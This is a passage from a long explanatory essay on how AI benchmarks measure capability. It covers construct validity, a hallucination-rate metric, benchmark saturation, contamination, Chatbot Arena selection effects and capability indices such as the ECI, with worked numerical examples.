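| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Of the definitions given, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the concept, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. Therefore, only about 41% of all the benchmarks (0.782 × 0.522) had a definition that experts widely accept. The 53.4% figure is a generous measure of validation because it counts makers who presented any evidence, convincing or not.

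The table also shows that about a third of the makers looked for something like convergent evidence. But Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives a false sense of security. Two benchmarks that draw on the same flawed problems will tend to agree, and 42.6% of the benchmarks reused data from earlier ones.

The reviewers' judgements were only moderately reliable. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, chosen at random, and their average agreement was 0.524 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected from random answers and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, a kappa of 0.524 means that two reviewers agree about 76% of the time. Differences of a few percentage points in the table therefore mean little, but reviewer disagreement can't easily explain such a large shortage of statistical testing. The review also leaves out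 benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference.

Bean and colleagues examined one benchmark, GSM8K, in detail. It consists of school mathematics word problems, and its makers presented it as a way to probe informal reasoning. The reviewers judged it generally valid for school mathematics. They found it less clear that it measures "logical reasoning", partly because the problems also test reading comprehension and nobody had measured how much each skill contributes.

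### Finding the abilities behind the scores

A latent factor model is a statistical way to check convergent and discriminant validity across many benchmarks at once. It treats each score as a mixture of a few hidden abilities, called factors. With two factors, a model's score on benchmark *i* is:

xᵢ = Lᵢ₁f₁ + Lᵢ₂f₂ + eᵢ

Here f₁ and f₂ are the model's levels of the two abilities. The loadings Lᵢ₁ and Lᵢ₂ give the benchmark's dependence on each, and eᵢ covers everything peculiar to that benchmark, such as confusing instructions. Take three invented benchmarks:

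| Benchmark | Loading on factor 1 | Loading on factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Research mathematics | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| History quiz | 0.1 | 0.8 |

If the scores are in standard units and the two factors are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is found by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the products. For the two mathematics benchmarks it is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.58, and for competition mathematics and history it is only 0.16. An analyst starts with the correlations, estimates the loadings that best reproduce them, and then has to decide what to call each factor. "Mathematical ability" would be a reasonable name for the first.

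Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried this on real scores from 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks, including detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The work is an Oxford master's thesis, released in February 2026; Kearns also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor, and parameter count explained about 47% of the differences between models on it (R² = 0.474), although the analysis used no information about size. Kearns concludes that the factor is a stand-in for size, and that the same is true of the "Artificial General Ability" that Ilić and Gignac reported in 2024 from a similar analysis.

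That conclusion is stronger than the correlation justifies. Larger models may really be more capable across tasks, just as older children know more words than younger ones. Cronbach and Meehl considered a similar case and wrote that an intelligence-test item would be suspect if it correlated at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren. The correlation here is about 0.69 (R² = 0.474), so much of the variation in Kearns's factor has some other source. The finding is still a serious problem for anyone who reads such a factor as pure ability, since size alone accounts for nearly half of its variation.

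Kearns's proposed correction puts size into the equations. Each ability becomes the level expected for a model of that size, plus or minus the amount by which the particular model departs from it:

f = w × log(number of parameters) + residual

The corrected version also converts scores using an S-shaped curve, borrowed from item response models, to allow for lucky guesses and for scores that level off near 100%. Three factors then replace the single dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns links them to simple counting and parsing, to an intuitive grasp of meaning, and to reasoning over several steps.

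The evidence for the correction is mixed. Converting the scores without adding size produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the conversion accounts for most of the result. Adding size improved two statistics that penalise needless complexity, but worsened the measures of overall fit. The corrected version predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis with a lower average error than a rival method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.637). A simpler precaution is to compare models of similar size and see whether the supposed ability still distinguishes them.

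### A misleading name: the hallucination rate

Even a metric with an exact formula can mislead if its name suggests a different quantity. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions that instructs models to answer only when confident. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define it as:

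hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

Correct answers do not appear in the formula. The rate therefore measures how readily a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, whereas many readers will take it for the share of answers that are false. Two invented models show the difference, leaving partly correct answers aside:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
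| Right | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong | 20% | 17.5% |
| Declined | 20% | 52.5% |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 25% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 25% | 37% |

Model B's hallucination rate is half of Model A's, but it gives almost as many wrong answers, and a larger share of the answers it gives are wrong.

Real models show the same pattern. In Jackson and colleagues' results, Claude 4.1 Opus was right on 36% of questions and wrong on about 31%, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 49%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of only 26%, but it was right on just 16% of questions and wrong on about 22%, so more than half of its answers were wrong. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of a revised set of questions, with a net score (right minus wrong) of 46. It was therefore wrong on 22%, although its hallucination rate works out at about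 69%. A low rate does not require much knowledge either. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard listed MiniCPM5-1B, a small model, with the lowest rate, 1%.

The news article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* misdefined the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and a rate of 88%, which cannot both be true under that definition because they add up to more than 100%. The rate actually covers only the questions the model did not answer correctly, so the model gave wrong answers to 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions.

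The firm has used "hallucinate" in different ways. When it launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) wrote that all but three models were more likely to "hallucinate" than to answer a difficult question correctly, which compares wrong answers with right ones. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra "hallucinates half as much" as its predecessor, citing a fall in its rate from 92% to 51%. That was a fair summary, since accuracy had changed by only 4 points and the number of wrong answers had also roughly halved. If accuracy had changed a lot, the number of wrong answers could have changed by a very different proportion from the rate.

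### Whether tests for people suit models

Many benchmarks use exams written for people, and some researchers doubt that a good score shows the same ability in a model as in a person. A student who passes a mathematics exam can usually solve the same problems when they are reworded, so examiners rarely test for that. A language model may fail when the wording changes, or may have seen the problems in training. A similar doubt applies to time horizons, which rate models by how long people take to do the tasks that the models can complete.

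The statistics may not carry over to AI models either, because factor analysis normally assumes a representative sample from a stable population. Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the population of models changes quickly. Many models are also closely related. Ilić and Gignac cut their collection from 3,862 models to 591, largely to remove redundant ones. Kearns kept nearly all of the leaderboard, so the sample of 4,395 models contains less independent evidence than its size suggests.

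The best reply is that, under construct validity, testers could never simply assume such a transfer. Evidence from students supports conclusions about students, so anyone who gives their exam to a model has to gather new evidence from models. Construct validation can also reveal when human categories don't fit models. Ilić and Gignac tried to sort benchmark tasks by a standard theory of human cognitive abilities and could not get an acceptable fit. Kearns therefore recommends building categories from models' own results, and Bean and colleagues advise adding reworded items that probe known weaknesses of language models.

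Psychology offers AI researchers a method for validating measures, which Cronbach and Meehl recommended. But Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists use it, and that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is therefore unknown.

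## How benchmarks stop being informative

A benchmark can measure the right ability and still lose its value as models improve and developers get to know it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest that models can reach in practice. If the top models tie at a lower level, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a better model may still pull ahead.

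To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the standard error of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE(s₁ − s₅)

S = exp(−R²)

The index S is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its error, and close to 0 when the gap is large relative to its error. Of the 60 text-based benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which counts as high saturation. Scores on some of the 29 may only have stagnated below the ceiling, because the formula doesn't account for how close they are to it.

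The figure of 29 also depends on how the standard error is calculated. The usual formula divides by the number of items, *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. Suppose a benchmark has 500 items and the first and fifth models score 92% and 90%. The index is 0.95 with their formula, which counts as "very high" saturation, and 0.29 with the usual one, which counts as "low". When they tried the usual formula on all 60 benchmarks, the ranking stayed similar (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band out of five. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are most saturated than about how many are saturated.

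Akhtar and colleagues also recorded 14 properties of each benchmark. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Larger benchmarks had lower index values, partly because their standard errors are smaller. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this difference could easily be chance. Using multiple-choice questions or keeping test data secret made no clear difference to saturation.

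### Models reach the ceiling

The simplest cause of saturation is that models answer almost every question correctly. Their scores bunch together near 100%, and the few remaining errors give little basis for comparison. If the benchmark was valid, this is good news because the models have mastered the task, but comparing them further requires a harder test.

Humanity's Last Exam was a response to this problem. The exam's paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), notes that models were scoring over 90% on MMLU, an older set of multiple-choice exam questions. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to the 2,500 questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes, according to Epoch AI.

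*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) reported a best score of 8% on its benchmark in early 2025. By 1 April, the leading model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) had scored 18.6%. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists 46.4% as the best score on Scale AI's leaderboard on 1 May 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

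These scores aren't fully comparable, since one covers only questions without images and the last comes from a test that allowed tools. But tools probably explain little of the rise. HLE's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version split evenly between reasoning and knowledge, which Artificial Analysis runs without tools. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, according to the firm's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*.

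Stricter scoring can also make an easy test informative again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, uses 544 elementary prompts in families of four. One task is to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96–98% of single attempts right, but scored from 80.5% to 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently across a whole family. The stricter rule widens the gaps between the models, but it leaves only 136 families to score, so each result has a standard error of up to about 3 percentage points.

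### The answer key is wrong

Errors in a benchmark's answer key lower the score a model can get by answering correctly. If the key is wrong on 10% of questions, a model that answers everything correctly scores about 90%, and a model can gain points by making the same mistakes as the key. The usual sign of such errors is that several strong models independently agree on an answer that the key marks wrong.

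*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Experts reviewed each question and answer, and several models attempted each question eight times to reveal conflicts with the answer key. For questions that looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections and another group of experts decided between them.

| Result of the check | Questions | Share |
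|---|---|---|
| Correct as published | 668 | 27% |
| Corrected | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Eight models scored 7–10 points higher on the verified version, and 30–40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong. The corrections are probably improvements, but the method may inflate the models' scores somewhat, because reviewers had more reason to check an answer the models disagreed with than a wrong answer the models had also given.

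Faulty tests cause a similar problem in programming benchmarks. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects. Stronger tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's solutions that had passed the original tests. With the corrected results, the number of agents statistically tied with the leader fell from 23 to five.

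However, correcting the key did not reliably rank agents with adjacent scores. It reversed the order of 8 of the 18 adjacent pairs that had different scores, about as many as deleting the same share of passes at random. A better key can identify a leading group, but separating agents this close together requires more tasks or more informative grades.

### Pass/fail grading is too coarse

The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified scored within 3.6 points of each other, but the benchmark reliably detects only differences of about 6 points. Each agent solved 76–80% of the tasks, so all of them still had tasks left to solve. Dong and colleagues attribute much of the saturation in agent benchmarks to grading. A pass-or-fail grade gives little information about how an agent performed on each task, and an agent that far exceeds the standard gets the same grade as one that just meets it.

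Dong and colleagues re-scored published results from eight benchmarks. The clearest case was ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests where entrants look for the best solution they can find. Its normal contest scores separated the top ten models into three groups. When the researchers instead passed any result that matched the median human contestant, all ten models tied, and five of them passed 39 of the 40 contests. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score separated the newer models, but 89% of the older ones then failed every contest.

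Their alternative is a graded score:

s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))

G is 1 if the work passes a basic check that it is valid, and 0 if it fails. J is the quantity that the task measures, such as running time. J_base is a baseline result and J_ref is a reference, such as an expert's result. Suppose a program takes 80 seconds at first and an expert gets it down to 40:

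| Running time after the agent's changes | Pass/fail against the expert | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | Fail | 0 |
| 60 seconds | Fail | 0.42 |
| 40 seconds | Pass | 1 |
| 20 seconds | Pass | 2 |
| 5 seconds | Pass | 3 |

Because of the logarithm, each halving of the time earns another point. The last agent would have earned 4 without the limit of 3, which prevents one task from dominating the average. On ALE-Bench, this score separated the top ten into three groups again.

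Terminal-Bench 2.0 also discards useful information. In one task, an agent has to make a slow database query faster. The test measures the running time and compares it with a limit, but reports only whether the agent passed. Dong and colleagues re-ran 13 such tasks and kept the measurements. On a task about optimising an investment portfolio, three models passed every time, but one typically made the program 10.9 times faster, while the other two typically made it only 1.3 times faster.

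The evidence that pass/fail grading causes saturation is strong for ALE-Bench and weaker elsewhere. Graded scoring ranked models slightly more finely on AlgoTune, which tests whether models can speed up numerical programs. It ranked them more coarsely on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions where pass/fail grades already separated the models. Graded scoring also requires tasks with a measurable quantity. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 compare a quantity with a limit, and Dong and colleagues found none in a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified. When an agent either fixes a bug or doesn't, the remaining ways to improve the benchmark are better tests and more tasks.

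### Items leak into training data

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. If a model can solve 74% of a certain kind of problem but has memorised the answers to a fifth of a benchmark, it will score about 79% (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 74%). An evaluator can check for contamination by comparing the model's score on the published items with its score on new items of equal difficulty. A much lower score on the new items suggests memorisation, but writing items of equal difficulty is hard, and companies rarely disclose their training data.

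Training on material that merely resembles a test can also raise a model's score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured this with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share from the arena. As that share rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks.

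The experiment did not involve leaked test items, but it shows that training on test-like data can double a benchmark score without a comparable general improvement. LMArena, the arena's operator, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard uses a language model as judge, so the result does not show an equal gain in human votes. This objection limits what the experiment shows about the arena, but it does not weaken the finding about benchmark scores.

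The usual protection is to keep test items secret. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private test sets in its index of model performance to 40% to make the index harder for companies to game. It also dropped GPQA-Diamond, which models had saturated.

In July 2026, NIST announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme of blind tests. Researchers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, developers volunteer models for testing, and NIST publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty (NIST, 2026). The first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*.

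NIST's AI model evaluation programme began with results from a single model, and the agency plans to accept only a few more tests and models in the first of four phases. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the agency warned that results on so few datasets may not predict performance in other applications.

Akhtar and colleagues' finding that secrecy made no clear difference to saturation is weak evidence against keeping test data secret, because only four of their 60 benchmarks had private test data. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the true saturation rate among private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%. Even if a secret test prevents memorisation, it can still saturate because models have become better at the task.

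However, outsiders can't check a hidden answer key. Zhai and colleagues could correct Humanity's Last Exam because they had its questions. Secrecy can also fail during testing, because a company that runs the model on its own computers receives the questions. Singh and colleagues point out that developers who serve their own models to Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt those models receive.

### Developers select and tune for the test

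Chatbot Arena gets new questions from users every day, but a developer can still enter many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues analysed records of 2 million comparisons from the site. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also has models there. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

Some of the advantage is luck. Suppose ten versions are equally good, but chance shifts their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 15 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 about 20 points too high. To test this on the arena, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

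LMArena replied that the two scores were within each other's margins of error. That is correct, but a developer can still publish the luckier score. LMArena's stronger objection was about the size of the effect. In the simulation by Singh and colleagues, the gain depended on how much variation they assumed, and their figures were inconsistent. They reported about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and noted that it shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive.

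New votes remove the luck but not the effect of tuning a model to please voters. The version that voters like best may not be the best for other purposes, or even the one the public gets, though LMArena argued that helping developers find their best version is good. Meta's experimental Llama 4 model came second on the leaderboard, but users noticed that the public release lacked the arena version's expressive, emoji-filled answers, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to people, in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025).

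Under Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a score from private testing now remains preliminary until the released model has received enough new votes. Arena also publishes a list of retired models and, since July 2025, a log of changes to its methods. It has not adopted the main recommendation of Singh and colleagues, to publish every result. Developers may still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw any version. The new policy therefore does more to correct lucky scores than to stop developers from tuning models to the arena.

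### Why replacements cost more each time

A replacement test must be too hard for the models that mastered the previous one, so its makers need rarer experts or longer tasks. Long tasks are especially expensive because evaluators usually pay people to complete them, to confirm that they are possible and to measure how long they take. Having people complete each of fifty 32-hour tasks twice requires 3,200 hours of specialist work, or more if some attempts fail, compared with 100 hours for fifty one-hour tasks. At a little over $300 an hour, the 3,200 hours cost $1 million.

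Grading adds to the work of building a benchmark. Dong and colleagues report that the makers of OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer, spent twice as much effort on each task's grading program as on the task itself. Models also continue to improve while a test is being developed. Leading models already complete most of the long tasks in the test suite from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

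Replacing a test also interrupts the record of progress. Dong and colleagues examined 57 model cards, the documents companies publish with new models, for seven companies' flagship models. In a typical card, only a third of the agent results were comparable with those for the company's previous flagship. Evaluators can reconnect the record by running a few older agents on both the old test and the new one. When Dong and colleagues tried this with the easier and harder halves of ALE-Bench, three agents were enough to come within 1–3 points of the accuracy of re-running every old model.

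## Combining many tests into one scale

A few models that take both an old test and a new one can connect the two records. A capability index extends this idea to dozens of benchmarks and gives each model a single number. Measuring trends over many years requires something like this index, because each benchmark is informative only for models within a certain range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built a common scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and explain the need for it with two examples. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much more capable, and the later models o1 and o3 would probably both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

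### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI publishes. It comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare pupils who had sat different exams. The simple model of ability and difficulty that NIST recommends for single questions belongs to the same family. The ECI treats a whole benchmark as one question and adds a slope:

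expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Take three models and two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1:

| Model | Ability | Score on easy benchmark (difficulty 0) | Score on hard benchmark (difficulty 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| B | 2 | 88% | 12% |
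| C | 4 | 98% | 50% |

The models are equally far apart in ability. On the easy benchmark, the first step up in ability adds 38 points and the second adds only 10, so someone who looked only at that benchmark would think progress had slowed. On the hard benchmark, progress seems to speed up over the same two steps.

The slope determines how quickly scores rise as ability passes the benchmark's difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, explains that a test whose questions are all about equally hard is sensitive over a narrow range of ability, while one with a wide mix of questions covers a wider range less precisely. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty on the ECI scale. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model has to gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with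 a slope of 0.08, it has to gain about 35.

When a model has taken two tests, its scores link them, so models that share no test can still be compared. Suppose that A and B take only the easy benchmark and that B and C take only the hard one. On the easy benchmark, A scores 50% and B scores 88%, which puts B two units above A. On the hard one, B scores 12% and C scores 50%, which puts C two units above B and therefore four above A. This assumes that the hard benchmark has a slope of 1. If its slope were 2, C would be only one unit above B. Estimating the slope as well requires at least two models of different ability that took both tests, and preferably many more, because real scores are noisy.

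Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A program searched for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced these scores. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index itself uses 41 benchmarks and a Bayesian version of the method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model.

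The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling the abilities and difficulties while halving the slopes. In the original paper, GPT-5 had an ability of 2.65. Epoch AI then rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. GPT-5's number is 15% higher, but that doesn't mean it is 15% more capable. Because all the values are estimated together, a model's number can also shift slightly when other models' results are added.

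The estimates are least certain for the newest benchmarks. When almost every model scores near zero, the test's difficulty is hard to estimate, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates it. Their formula also assumes that one number can describe a model, but Claude models did better than it predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI therefore publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score even if it is very capable in its field.

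### A weighted average

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler. It is a weighted average of nine evaluations, with equal weight given to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis chooses the weights, whereas the ECI's are derived statistically. FrontierCode 2.0, a private set of programming tasks, counts for 15%, so a model that scores 10 points higher on it gains 1.5 points on the index. One evaluation compares pairs of models' work to produce an Elo rating, as in chess. To include this rating in the average, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50%.

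When version 5 launched on 27 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 came first on only three of the nine evaluations, while five other models between them led the other six. It scored 58 at the maximum effort setting and 35 at low effort, which cost about a tenth as much.

A reader can recalculate a weighted average by hand and see how much each test contributes. But the average falls when Artificial Analysis replaces easy tests with hard ones. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0, released in January 2026, dropped three benchmarks that AI companies had long cited in their marketing. Several more revisions followed that year. The blogger datamager noticed that the top score had fallen from 69 in August 2025 to 61 in August 2026, although the leading models had improved. Datamager recalculated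 the history with an item response model and found a steady rise, because such a model attributes low scores on a new test to the test's difficulty. Artificial Analysis addressed the problem by launching a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to follow models over time on one continuous scale.

### Expert ratings

The OECD combines evidence by expert judgement. Its AI Capability Indicators use five-level scales for nine human abilities, including language, social interaction, creativity and the manipulation of objects. According to CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*, level 1 covers tasks that experts widely consider solved, and level 5 means performance equivalent to that of humans in real-world contexts. More than 50 experts helped develop the scales over five years. They rated current AI systems between levels 2 and 3.

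These scales cover abilities that the other two indices largely leave out, such as handling objects, and policymakers can understand the levels without knowing any benchmark. However, the ratings are updated slowly. The OECD released the indicators on 3 June 2025 with ratings its experts had finalised in November 2024, so the ratings are now two years old and predate GPT-5. According to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, an update was due in early 2026, but the OECD still presents the indicators as a beta version.

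The OECD (2026) has used them to estimate how exposed occupations are to AI. It compares the abilities an occupation requires with those of current systems and calculates a "capability gap", which is smallest for administrative work and routine information processing. If this calculation adds up differences between levels, it counts the step from level 2 to level 3 as equal to the step from level 4 to level 5. The written descriptions put the levels in order but give no reason to think the steps between them are equal.

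### Has progress accelerated?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, looked for changes in the pace of progress on four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model is predicted to complete half the time
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on the second version of WeirdML

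For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves to the early data and checked how well each curve predicted later results, mainly those of the following six months. The curves ranged from a single straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. They also prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in the days between releases so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

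The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. Several smoother accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the study does not establish an exact growth rate. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best.

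The three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. Developers have deliberately aimed to improve these skills, using such checks in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Progress may not have accelerated in work that is harder to check. WeirdML also involves programming, but a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Either this difference or a lack of data would explain why WeirdML shows no acceleration, since it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

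The three measures overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. FrontierMath, for example, contributes to both the ECI and the mathematics index. The explanation is also hard to separate from a change in what the ECI measures. If newer benchmarks mostly test mathematics and programming, reasoning models will rise on the ECI partly because it now gives more weight to what they do best.

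### Order and distance

An ordinal scale only puts things in order, as finishing places do in a race. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts. Saying that ability has accelerated requires an interval scale, because it means comparing the size of one year's gain with another's. Epoch AI treats the ECI as an interval scale, writing that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150.

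Benchmark scores cannot show that this is so. Suppose the best model's ability C rises by one unit a year. An analyst could describe the same models by a different number, T = e^C, and the same benchmarks by E = e^D. The formula for the expected score then becomes:

expected score = 1 / (1 + (E / T)^α)

| Year | C | Gain in C | T | Gain in T | Score on a benchmark of difficulty 0, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
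| 0 | 0 | – | 1.0 | – | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 88% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 20.1 | 12.7 | 95% |

Progress is steady on the first scale and accelerates on the second. Both scales rank the models in the same order and predict the same score for every model on every benchmark, so benchmark results give no reason to prefer either one. The equal steps of the ECI depend on the convention of measuring ability by C and on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and slope. An analyst who drops that assumption can stretch or compress parts of the scale and still fit the data.

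The objection applies to Epoch AI's study too. Several smooth accelerating curves fitted the ECI nearly as well as the two straight lines, and a suitable change of scale would turn any one of those curves into a straight line. The study therefore shows acceleration in the ECI as Epoch AI constructed it, but concluding that ability itself accelerated requires further assumptions.

In practice, distances on these scales are also much less stable than rankings. Economists have begun to rely on both. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) places 733 model versions on its own item response scale, with GPT-4o at zero. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a similar scale, based on 4,605 scores for 782 models, to estimate how fast the price of a given level of capability has fallen. If a new model costs the same as an old one but is better, that price has fallen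 by an amount that depends on how much better the new model is.

Zhu tested the scale by removing six benchmarks whose results suggested contamination. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings. But under two of three statistical methods, the estimated contribution of rising capability to the fall in prices shrank to about half. Under the third, the estimate changed less, and the change could have been due to chance. Zhu concludes that agreement on rankings does not justify claims about levels or increments.

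The Artificial Analysis index has the same weakness. On version 4.3, the best model with open weights, which anyone can download and run, was 3 points behind the leader. On version 5 the gap was 12 points, counting as open a model whose developer had not yet released the weights. How far open models seem to trail therefore depends on the version of the index.

### Predicting outside results

A scale can still earn its units by predicting something beyond the tests that produced it. Decibels are a convention too, but an engineer can convert them into sound power. Ho and colleagues looked for a similar conversion between their ability estimates and METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both and checked it on the rest. The result was:

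time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The fit was close (R² = 0.85), compared with a median R² of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. By this formula, a gain of 0.19 units anywhere on the scale doubles the length of task a model can complete (ln 2 / 3.69 = 0.19). When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a doubling corresponded to about 5 ECI points. The gap between two models' scores therefore indicates how much longer a task one can complete than the other, at least for the software tasks that dominate METR's tests.

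The reply answers part of the objection by showing that distances on the ECI are informative, since they predict task length better than most single benchmarks do. But ability and time horizons both rose over the years the data cover, and any two quantities that rise together will correlate. A stricter test would check whether the ECI predicts differences in time horizon among models released in the same month. The formula may also fail for later models, which Epoch AI allows for by limiting the figure of 5 points to the time of the launch.

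The conversion also doesn't settle whether ability itself grows steadily or exponentially. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, which the formula converts into a time horizon that grows more than sevenfold each year (e^(3.69 × 0.55) = 7.6). Both descriptions fit the same models. Someone planning how much work to give an AI system can use the time horizon, because hours of work have a meaning outside the index. For the same reason, the break in METR's time horizons is better evidence of acceleration than the break in the ECI. METR's break means that the time horizon now takes fewer months to double, and relabelling the ability scale would not change how many months that takes.

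## Measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can finish

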